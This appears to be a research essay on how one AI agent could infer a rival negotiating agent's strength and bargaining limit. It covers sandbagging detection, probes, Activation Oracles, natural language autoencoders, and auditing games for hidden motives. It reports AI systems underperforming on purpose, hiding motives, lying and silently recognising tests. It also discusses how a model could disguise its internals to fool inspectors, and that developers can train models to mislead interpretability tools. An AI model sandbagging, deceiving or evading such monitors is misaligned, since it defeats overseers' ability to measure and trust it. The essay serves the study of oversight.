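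Fine-tuning can recover an ability because a model may keep the knowledge in its weights without using it. One example contains far too little information to teach a model chemistry or programming, but it can change which existing abilities the model uses. A large jump in performance therefore suggests that the ability was already there. Tic-tac-toe was an exception because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the game in the example.

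The training example has to come from the task in question. Training on other tasks exposed Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but would not reliably detect a model that underperforms on only one task. Training the models not to refuse requests exposed neither Cedar nor Oak.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the inspectors kept suspecting it. Such gains are a serious problem for anyone trying to prove dishonesty, but A mainly needs to know how strong B could be. If one example makes B 10 points better, B's owner could supply that example before a fight, so the higher score is the more useful estimate. However, Baobab's gain was close to the 13 points that Oak gained from its password, so the size of the jump doesn't show how much B was hiding.

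Taylor and colleagues caution that training may restore performance more easily in models trained to respond to a password than in a model that underperforms for its own reasons, because that model might resist the training. They studied only ten models, including five simpler ones in a practice round, and one team of inspectors, so their results don't establish a general detection rate. B may also refuse to hand over its weights for training unless a sealed environment protects them.

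### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently during an inspection because it recognises that it is being inspected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns activations into readable text. In May 2026, Anthropic used it to estimate how often Claude models suspected they were being tested but didn't say so.

| Setting | Share with signs of unspoken suspicion |
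|---|---|
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability | 26% |
| Real conversations, from users who had agreed to share them | Under 1% |

Claude never mentioned the suspicion in the destructive-coding test. But the text the method produces can be wrong, and sometimes includes details that were not in the conversation. Anthropic looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them by other means.

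These figures suggest that A can't assume B is unaware of being tested just because B doesn't mention it, though they don't show that Claude performed worse when it suspected a test. A's tests should look as much like B's ordinary work as possible. Records of work that B did before the talks would be even better, if A can verify them.

### Why ability is getting harder to measure

Measurement is becoming more difficult even when a model does its best. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR uses a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable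 Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the horizon of leading models doubling every four months, and the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. A four-month-old estimate of B could therefore be badly out of date if B has since moved to a newer model.

Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

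Time horizon estimates also depend on how long people are assumed to need for each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions about these times. But a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A and B can avoid much of this problem by comparing their results on the same tasks, which requires no human baseline. They would still have to judge how a lead on those tasks translates into odds of winning.

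Work that requires judgement is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If A and B's dispute depends more on strategy than on coding, automatically scored tests may be weak evidence of who would win.

### What the weights show without running the model

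No published method can reliably predict from an unfamiliar large language model's weights alone how well it will do on a new task. The weights show the model's size and architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect), but size is a poor guide to ability, as the inspectors learned from Yew.

Weights also carry traces of training. Moreira and Lumburovska asked eleven AI agents to investigate models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights, disguised so that the agents couldn't match them to public versions. In some tasks, the agents could run the models as well as inspect their weights. Three agents found every block of layers that the researchers had copied in from another model. Four were fairly good at identifying a model's training datasets, while the other seven did no better than guessing. No agent was good at telling whether a model had been trained on its data one, three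 or ten times.

AI can be excellent at answering questions about a network when the weights alone determine the answer. In Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's study, GPT-6 Astra got all 448 such problems right. When the answer depended on data it hadn't seen, such as photographs, it got 514 of 742 right. In one of those tasks, which was similar to A's problem, Astra had to decide which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy. When the repairs fell within 3 to 6 points of the pass mark, it succeeded in only 2 of 27 attempts, although it could run the networks up to 50 times.

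All these networks were tiny compared with a large language model, but this limit may not last. Astra solved 13 of 30 problems chosen because it had done badly on that type of task, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29.

Prediction works better within a family of similar models. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) predicted how adapters would score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, without running the model. The predictions were off by 0.32 percentage points on average and had a 0.99 correlation with the real scores. But the predictor had learned from other adapters with known scores, all made for the same base model and tested on the same questions. A would need a similar collection of models related to B, with honest scores for the contested task.

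Other methods measure overall quality by breaking each layer's weights into separate patterns and comparing their strengths. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) reports that better models tend to have a few patterns much stronger than the rest. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026), one such measure predicted almost perfectly how many of a network's training labels were wrong, but it failed when the training settings varied. A and B would probably have trained their models with different settings, so A could not rely on such a measure to compare them.

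*Weight Oracles* (2026) takes a more direct approach, training a language model to read the weights of small transformers, the type of network used in language models, and predict their output for a given input. The trained model's predictions were 99% accurate on transformers it hadn't seen before, but it makes them by working through each transformer's calculations in steps, which amounts to running the transformer.

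## Reading goals and reservation values from a model's internals

B's reservation value depends on more than its strength. Two agents with the same chance of winning can have different reservation values because they have different instructions, value the prize differently or differ in how much they mind fighting. Since 2024, researchers have built tools that translate a model's activations into plain English, and simpler tools can turn activations into scores. A could try to find B's reservation value with these tools, but its chance of success depends on the form that value takes inside B.

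### Three forms that a limit can take

| Form | Example | Where it could appear | How to check a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limit | B's prompt forbids it to accept less than 50 | In the context, and in the activations while B uses it | Compare it with the prompt |
| Trained preference | Training has made B care a lot about this kind of prize | In the activations while B considers the prize | Compare it with many of B's choices |
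| Willingness to fight | B would refuse 45 if A threatened it first | Perhaps nowhere until A makes the threat | Put B or a copy in that situation |

A limit written in B's input should be the easiest to read, because B's activations have to represent the number for B to act on it. Anyone building a reader can also write thousands of prompts with different limits and know the correct value for each.

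If A can see B's whole context, it may not need the activations. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave the agent its reservation price in the prompt and asked it to write one to three sentences about its strategy, which the other side never saw. An inspector could read both. Activations become useful when B keeps its context secret or might not follow it, as when GPT-4.1 sold goods below its own cost in negotiations run by Bergemann and colleagues.

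A trained preference is harder to read because no sentence in the context states it, so researchers have to infer it from choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much weight a model gives to price and to other features of the options. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives what the model would pay for that feature. The estimates were similar whether or not the model chose its words partly at random. But a persona in the prompt could make a model pick the cheapest option every time, so a preference that is stable under one prompt can disappear under another.

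Willingness to fight is the hardest to read, because B may not work out its response to a threat until it receives one. If A reads B's activations before making a threat, they may contain nothing about how B would respond. A would then have to predict what B will compute if threatened.

### Linear probes

The simplest reader is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each of an activation's numbers, *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on, by a fixed weight and adds the results:

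score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

Researchers fit a probe's weights to examples with known answers. The probe takes almost no compute to run, but it measures only the property it was fitted to detect.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that probes can predict which outcomes a model prefers, and that they do so more accurately in larger models. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a more detailed test on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Gemma saw two tasks at a time and chose which to complete. From its choices among 10,000 tasks, the study gave each task a score *μ*, so that the probability of choosing task X over task Y is

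P(X over Y) = Φ(*μ*<sub>X</sub> − *μ*<sub>Y</sub>)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of 1 means about 84%. The probe then learned to predict each task's score from Gemma's activations when it was given that task alone, just before it began to respond.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real scores, and the probe correctly predicted 77% of Gemma's choices. On topics absent from its training examples, the correlation was 0.82. A similar predictor that used only the text of the tasks reached 0.35, so the probe did more than recognise popular topics.

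The predictions also changed when Gemma's instructions did. Some prompts told Gemma that it loved or hated a subject, such as cheese. For tasks on that subject, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in Gemma's choices. Another test altered one sentence in the ten-sentence biography of a character Gemma was playing. The probe ranked the relevant task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases and second in the other four.

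This is promising for A, because B's limit depends on its prompt as well as its training. But A has to take the reading under the prompt that B will use. With the simple love-or-hate prompts, Gemma's preferences had a correlation of only 0.11 with its usual ones. The probe predicted preferences fairly well for a Midwestern businessman persona (0.74), but did poorly on a villain (0.38) and failed on a sadist (−0.16). A probe calibrated on a polite B could therefore be wrong about a B whose owner had told it to be ruthless. A probe trained on the villain did much better on the sadist (0.68), so A should include aggressive personas in the probe's training examples.

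To see whether Gemma uses what the probe detects, the study added the probe's pattern to the activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. This changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, but only in pairs where Gemma initially had no strong preference. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to both Gemma and Qwen-3.5-122B.

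A probe like this ranks options, but A needs to know the smallest offer B would accept instead of fighting. A could compare the probe's score for fighting with its scores for offers of 20, 30, 40 and 50, and treat the lowest offer that scores above fighting as B's limit. Nobody seems to have tried this. Near its limit, B values fighting and accepting almost equally, and the probe is most likely to make mistakes when ranking options that are so close.

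A could instead ask B whether its limit is at least 50 and use a probe to check whether the answer is a lie. Results for lie detectors are mixed. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors have difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of lie, especially when nothing in the conversation reveals the lie. A bluff about a private limit is usually a lie of this kind. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), however, probes trained on an unusually varied set of false statements were highly effective on models lying about a hidden goal, where earlier probes had failed.

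A detector with a high average score can also miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), the probe scored a randomly chosen case of falsification higher than a randomly chosen neutral one 97.9% of the time. But when set to flag only 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsification cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. How such error rates affect A's offer depends on the stakes. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini agents, so they could detect only what the transcripts contained.

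### Activation Oracles

A probe needs a new set of examples for every question. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) proposed a more flexible method, in which a language model takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. This method could uncover instructions hidden in the other model's prompt, where a negotiator's limit is usually stated.

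Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers of this kind on a wider range of tasks. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and an early layer of the oracle adds one activation from the target model at each placeholder. If *v* is the target's activation and *h* is what the oracle has computed at that position, the new value is

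*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The double bars denote length, so the formula scales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it. The oracle then answers as if it had read the activation. It learns to do this from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the target's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after an activation. Training took 10 hours of chip time for an 8-billion-weight model and 90 for a 70-billion-weight one, so two negotiating companies could easily afford it.

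One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had not been trained on activations from these versions. In the test most similar to reading a written limit, the target's prompt contained a secret instruction in coded form. The oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. But Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that prompting the target until it gave the secret away worked better, so A should try that first.

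The oracle also examined six models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. It read the difference between each model's activations before and after that training, and another AI used the oracle's answers to guess what had changed. The guesses received an average grade of 2 out of 5, about the same as for an existing method that needed separate tuning for each task. A 2 meant the AI had identified the subject, such as risky financial advice. Higher grades required noticing that something was wrong with the model. A similar result for B might reveal that its training involved tough bargaining, but not how tough B had become.

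Facts a model learned in training are harder to extract than instructions in its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models on the tastes of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence containing a person's name. The oracle named the right taste about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered over 80% of questions about these people correctly.

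Oracles also guess without indicating how sure they are. In one trial, an oracle asked which number a model was about to produce in a calculation kept giving the same few numbers, which suggests that oracles may struggle to read a price. Asking several times helps. With newer oracles on the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but that much agreement occurred in only about a fifth of cases.

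It can also be unclear whether an answer describes the target's thinking or the oracle's own. If the activations show that B is a mining company's agent and the prize is a mine, the oracle might infer a likely limit that B never considered. A related problem is *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from an activation and answers from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as a reason oracles are difficult to evaluate. Text inversion matters for trained preferences, which aren't written in any text. It wouldn't be a problem for A if B's limit is written down, because the text contains the number A wants.

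### Natural language autoencoders

An Activation Oracle learns from questions with known answers. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, can learn mostly without such questions, because it checks its descriptions of activations by converting them back into activations and comparing the result with the originals. Anthropic used it to detect when models suspected they were being tested but didn't say so.

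It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The first, the *verbalizer*, takes an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Suppose the verbalizer examined B as an offer of 45 arrived. It might write "negotiator comparing the offer with a minimum of 50", and the reconstructor would turn those words back into a list of numbers. The closer the numbers are to the original, the larger the verbalizer's reward. Researchers measure success as

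1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average of all activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. According to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. Each read a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

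This score does not require readable English, so Anthropic first trains both parts on summaries of text written by Claude, then penalises the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

Anthropic tested the method in an *auditing game*, in which an auditor tries to discover what researchers have trained a model to hide. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor won if it found that motive. In earlier games, auditors had succeeded by tracing the habits back to the training data. Without that data, auditors with autoencoders won 12% to 15% of the time, while those with other tools won less than 3% of the time.

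A would face similar conditions, since B's developer is unlikely to share its training data. The improvement is large, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of games, even though the motive affected much of what the model did. B's willingness to fight might affect only one decision, which could make it harder to detect.

Autoencoders can also reveal information that a model fails to report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge things like an essay writer's native language. Qwen usually did better when it saw descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the essay. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone. A should therefore check whether a strong model can infer B's limit from the conversation before concluding that reading B's activations revealed it.

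### Reading a customised model

Each autoencoder is trained on one model, and B will often be a customised version of a public one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new autoencoder for every version would cost more than the audit. It therefore applied existing autoencoders, unchanged, to twelve models trained to conceal a word. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

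If A also has the public version, it can read the difference between the two versions' activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word this way for most of their test models, and additional training on such differences improved the results. This might work for a trained preference but would be less useful for a written limit, which doesn't change the weights.

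### Invented details and vague answers

The most serious practical objection to autoencoders is that their descriptions contain fabricated claims. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that claims from the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder fit the text 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named things and 24% for details. A should therefore trust a description more on a theme, such as B's reluctance to fight, than on a detail, such as B's limit of 50.

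Besides looking for recurring themes, as Anthropic does, developers can train the reader to be more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones, but when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the retrained one described the setting only as probably a university. The vaguer description was less likely to be false, but neither helped identify where the event was.

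Adding the reward only for a short period at the end worked better, improving accuracy substantially while increasing vagueness only slightly. A could also avoid vagueness by using an oracle or a probe to answer a narrower question. In the worked example, A needs only to distinguish a limit of 20 from one of 50, which should be easier than finding the exact number.

### What the reconstruction score measures

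A description can produce a good reconstruction even if most of it is false. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* showed this by training one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's honest summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with nonsense. The second started with a much lower reconstruction score but finished at 0.68, close to the first's 0.70. Only 0.7% of the second's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% of the first's. The nonsense summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor most of the information it needed.

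Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims one at a time by changing each to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. For a public autoencoder, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction score seems to depend mostly on the general subject. An autoencoder could describe B as "a negotiator with a minimum of 20" and receive nearly the same score if the minimum were 50.

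Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false phrase carried information that only the reconstructor could decode. One code in the marketplace used a fact that the target model hadn't yet read. A separately trained reconstructor relied much less on the coded phrases but still relied on the true ones. A and B could therefore check a reading with a reconstructor that was never trained with the verbalizer.

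Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is one of principle. A description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without correctly explaining what the activation does, just as a number plate identifies a car without explaining how its engine works.

Anthropic partly answers this by also testing whether changing a description changes what the model does. An autoencoder indicated that Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect the activation to the choice, but reply that the activation could still be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. This distinction matters less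 to A than to someone asking what B believes, because A only needs to know what B will accept.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that a probe can easily read certain facts. In a test on the small model Pythia-160M, an adversary rewrote descriptions to include lies while keeping a high reconstruction score. Probes on the specially trained model still ranked true claims above lies 95% of the time, while probes on an ordinary version did no better than chance. But this requires B's developer to cooperate before the talks, and developers can also train a model to mislead the tools that read it.

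### Cost

An autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to read every part of a long transcript. It is cheaper to average neighbouring activations and describe them together. Bazzani and Mossing found that this works for some facts but not others. Averaging over a passage in which a model had invented a result made the invention easier to detect, but averaging made a secret word harder to find because the word appeared mainly where the model began its reply.

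This objection matters more for monitoring millions of conversations than for a single negotiation, where A could read B's internals just at the few moments when B is about to answer an offer. But those may be the wrong moments, since B might decide on its limit while reading its instructions and hardly refer to it again.

### Behaviour that nothing has triggered yet

The readers are worst at predicting what a model would do if the situation changed, which is the question that matters most for willingness to fight. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thousands of odd behaviours found in ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called two numbers "max" and "min" although they weren't a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only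 once in 30 attempts.

An AI predictor then had to judge whether a change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. It saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use an Activation Oracle, an autoencoder or a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation into a list of recognisable concepts. None of the three tools made the predictor more accurate. This was true for two target models and three kinds of predictor, and it was still true after an AI spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

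The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. Among the changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder described this causal link for only 0.6%. A description of B might therefore mention both "threat" and "refusal" without showing whether B would refuse because of a threat.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations could show that a misleading hint had caused its wrong answer. Accuracy improved early in training and then leveled off, even with readers that drew on more layers. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

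Karvonen, Ong and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours they studied were simple mistakes or odd choices. A more deliberate plan might leave a clearer trace, and the tools may be better at detecting what a model believes now than at predicting what it would do. The researchers still conclude that claims about causes based on these tools are only suggestive. B's developer can also make A's task harder by choosing which situations B encounters while A is watching. If A can create the situation itself, making the threat to a copy of B and seeing how it responds is a better option than reading activations.

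### Has anyone read a bargaining limit?

No published study appears to have read a reservation value from a negotiating model's activations, though a few come close. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) uses the internal state of a small language model to predict whether an agent will accept an offer, but the small model only observes the public conversation and does not negotiate. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that play Diplomacy, and *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) alters internal features to change how agents play the prisoner's dilemma, but neither tries to recover a reservation value.

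The experiment would be fairly cheap, because the bargaining games already exist. In *Who Should Know What?*, for instance, each agent's private value is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100. Always guessing 60 would be wrong by 20 on average, so a useful reader must do much better than that. The experiment should compare four versions of B:

- The prompt states the limit.
- The prompt gives B a 60% chance of winning and a cost of 10, so B has to work out the limit of 50 itself.
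- The prompt contains no numbers, but training has taught B to refuse low offers.
- A threat late in the talks changes what B will accept, and the researchers take their reading before it arrives.

The researchers would need to establish B's real limit by making offers to copies of it, since the number in a prompt may not be the one B acts on. If *r* is the limit and *k* measures how sharply B switches from refusing to accepting, they could fit the results to

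P(B accepts *x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*x* − *r*)</sup>)

At an offer of exactly *r*, B accepts half the time. A small *k* would mean that B has no precise limit to read.

The main control would be to replay one conversation to many copies of B with different reservation values. Every message would be the same, so a reader could tell the copies apart only from their activations. In natural conversations, the reader would have to estimate B's reservation value more accurately than an opponent that sees only the messages. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Zhang and colleagues' test with a simulated trader, already requires each agent to estimate the other side's reservation value in every round, and these estimates would provide a baseline.

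Some copies should also have instructions to bluff. If a B with a limit of 20 keeps insisting on 50, its activations may contain both numbers, and the reader has to identify which one B will act on. Changing the suspected limit inside B and repeating the offer would show whether the reader had found the right one.

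## How accurate a reading must be before bluffing stops paying

Any method of reading B will sometimes be wrong, so A has to decide when a reading is good enough to act on. Suppose A has a reader, such as a probe, an autoencoder or a set of tests, that labels each B "strong" or "weak". It labels a strong B "strong" with probability *s*, and a weak B "strong" with probability *f*.

### The threshold for raising the offer

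In the original example, A starts with a 0.4 probability that B is strong and offers 20 unless that probability reaches 0.6. After a "strong" label, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a strong B by *s*/*f*:

new odds = (0.4 / 0.6) · (*s* / *f*)

A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5, so A raises its offer to 50 only if

*s* / *f* ≥ 1.5 / (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.25

A high hit rate is therefore not enough. A reader that recognises 90% of strong Bs but mislabels half of the weak ones as strong has a ratio of 1.8, so A should ignore it. A can use a reader that recognises only 30% of strong Bs if it mislabels just 10% of weak ones, because its ratio is then 3.

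Acting on a correct "strong" label gains A 20, because it keeps 50 instead of getting 30 from a fight. Acting on a wrong one costs A 30, because a weak B would have let it keep 80. A's average payoff if it trusts the labels is

60 + 0.4 · *s* · 20 − 0.6 · *f* · 30 = 60 + 8*s* − 18*f*

With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, a "strong" label raises A's estimate of the chance that B is strong to 73%, so A offers 50. A "weak" label lowers it to 14%, so A offers 20. War now happens only when the reader mislabels a strong B, so its probability falls from 40% to 8%. The average waste falls from 8 to 1.6, and A's average payoff rises from 60 to 62.8.

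Weak Bs benefit too, because a fifth of them get 50 by mistake. Of the 6.4 saved on average, they receive 3.6 and A receives 2.8. A should therefore pay no more than 2.8 for this inspection, compared with 8 for a perfect one.

### A weak B in disguise

A "strong" label raises a weak B's share from 20 to 50, so a weak B has good reason to change how it looks to the reader. If this raises *f* to 0.4, the ratio falls to 2 and A ignores the labels again.

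| Reader | *s* / *f* | Chance of war | A's average | Weak B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 60 | 20 |
| Perfect | – | 0% | 68 | 20 |
| *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.2 | 4 | 8% | 62.8 | 26 |
| *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.4 | 2 | 40% | 60 | 20 |

If B can fake how it appears under inspection, it can bluff that way instead of by making false claims. Inspection eliminates bluffing only if faking is difficult or requires a lot of resources.

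Suppose a disguise raises a weak B's chance of a "strong" label from 0.2 to 0.4. If A trusts the labels, the disguise is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 to a weak B, so no weak B will use one that costs more than 6. If it costs less, then in equilibrium seven in nine weak Bs disguise themselves, which lowers *s*/*f* to exactly 2.25, and A acts on only some of the "strong" labels. If the disguise costs 3, A acts on half of the "strong" labels and war happens 24% of the time. A's average payoff falls back to 60, erasing its gain from inspection.

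A can also make faking less attractive by treating weak Bs better. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study tests that a candidate can secretly cheat on at a cost. The examiner's best test sets a stricter standard than the examiner needs, and passes some unqualified candidates so that they don't bother to cheat. Qualified candidates still falsify their results to meet the stricter standard.

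In the worked example, A could commit to offering 25 instead of 20 after a "weak" label. A disguise would then be worth only 0.2 × 25 = 5 to a weak B. If using it also lowers B's payoff by 5, weak Bs have no reason to do so, war stays at 8%, and A averages 60.4. But this works only when faking is already barely worthwhile. If a disguise lowered B's payoff by 3, A would have to offer 35, and would lose more from the higher offer than it gains from the reading.

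Another approach is to limit the reward for looking strong. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) points out that when an imperfect check contradicts a claim, the claim was a lie, but when the check agrees, it may simply have failed. The best rule therefore limits how much the most favourable claims can earn. The large reward is a problem in the earlier deal, where A pays 60 for proof of strength. A correct label gains A only 10 and a wrong one costs it 40, so *s*/*f* must be at least 6. A reader with a ratio of 4 is accurate enough for an offer of 50 but not 60.

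### How better detection can lead to more lying

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, analyse a sender who commits in advance to a policy on when to lie. A detector catches each lie with probability *q* and never flags a true statement. If the receiver starts with probability *μ* and needs probability *t* before it will do what the sender wants, the detector doesn't help the receiver until *q* exceeds

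1 − *μ*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *μ*))

For A, with *μ* = 0.4 and *t* = 0.6, the threshold is a detection rate of 5/9, or about 56%. Below it, weak Bs offset better detection by lying more often. A weak B would claim to be strong 44% of the time if there were no detector, and 89% of the time if the detector caught half of all lies. In both cases, 44% of weak Bs lie undetected and A averages 60. This threshold is equivalent to the earlier one. If every B claims to be strong, an unflagged claim at that detection rate works like a "strong" label with *s* = 1 and *f* = 4/9, a ratio of 2.25.

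The result depends on the sender's commitment. Without commitment, weak detection can help both sides, because a strong sender can claim to be weak, and getting caught in that lie would prove that it is strong. Min and Ederer report that their main results still hold when the detector sometimes raises false alarms.

Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, find that making a detector more accurate increases lying if it catches few lies, because unflagged lies become more persuasive, but reduces lying if it already catches many. Because of false alarms, the best detector catches an intermediate share of lies rather than as many as possible.

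On the other hand, *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) finds that senders are more honest when the detector flags too much rather than too little. The two studies have different goals, and a detector that makes senders more honest may not lead to the best decisions. A can use its payoff formula to choose the reader's setting. It should make the reader quicker to label Bs "strong" only while each extra percentage point of *f* adds at least 2.25 percentage points to *s*.

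People may not behave as the theory predicts. In an experiment by Samad, senders lied no more often with a fact-checking device than without one, which suggests that they disliked lying. AI agents may not show the same restraint, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training a model to earn a profit made it less honest.

### Why published success rates are hard to use

To use a lie detector, A could ask B whether it is strong and treat an unflagged "yes" as a "strong" label. Then *s* is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, and *f* is 1 minus the hit rate. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has a hit rate of 56.8% at the 2% false-alarm setting, so the ratio *s*/*f* is 0.98 / 0.432 = 2.27, just above the threshold. At the 1% setting, the ratio is only 1.2.

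At the 2% setting, war would fall to just 0.8%, but A would gain less than 0.1 because 43% of weak Bs would get 50. Even this is optimistic, because the false-alarm rate is for a single turn and the hit rate is for a whole run. Over 20 turns with independent errors, an honest B would have a one-in-three chance of triggering a false alarm, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

Many audits don't measure false alarms. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58% with the best additional tool. But an investigator required to make ten guesses would also make ten about a model with no hidden behaviour. One tool, which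 altered activations to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

Anthropic's auditors also faced a model that certainly had a hidden motive, and they found it 12% to 15% of the time. Suppose A's reader recognised strong Bs 15% of the time. A "strong" label would then be useful only if *f* were below 6.7%. If *f* were 5%, the label would raise A's estimate from 40% to 67%, but its absence would lower the estimate only to 37%, so a positive finding can be valuable even when a negative one means very little.

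The technical report on that audit, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough false-alarm rate for a different task, detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. The reader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. In the audit, the reader examined a layer where earlier research had already found signs of the hidden motive. Readers trained on a later layer didn't reveal the motive, and A wouldn't know in advance which layer of B to read.

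Taylor and colleagues included honest models in their sandbagging contest. To win, the inspectors had to catch every underperformer without wrongly accusing any honest model. A test like this can measure both *s* and *f*, but would need many more models to estimate either well.

Tests on planted lies can also make a detector look better than it is. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector was almost perfect at recognising lies that a model had been instructed to tell but barely detected spontaneous ones. The spontaneous lies made up 9% of the deceptive answers from the smaller model and 4% from the larger one, so they would hardly affect the detector's overall score.

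Such a detector may be recognising the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this with responses that made no claim, and probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. A's reader might learn to recognise prompts that tell an agent to bluff, and miss a B that bluffs because training rewarded it.

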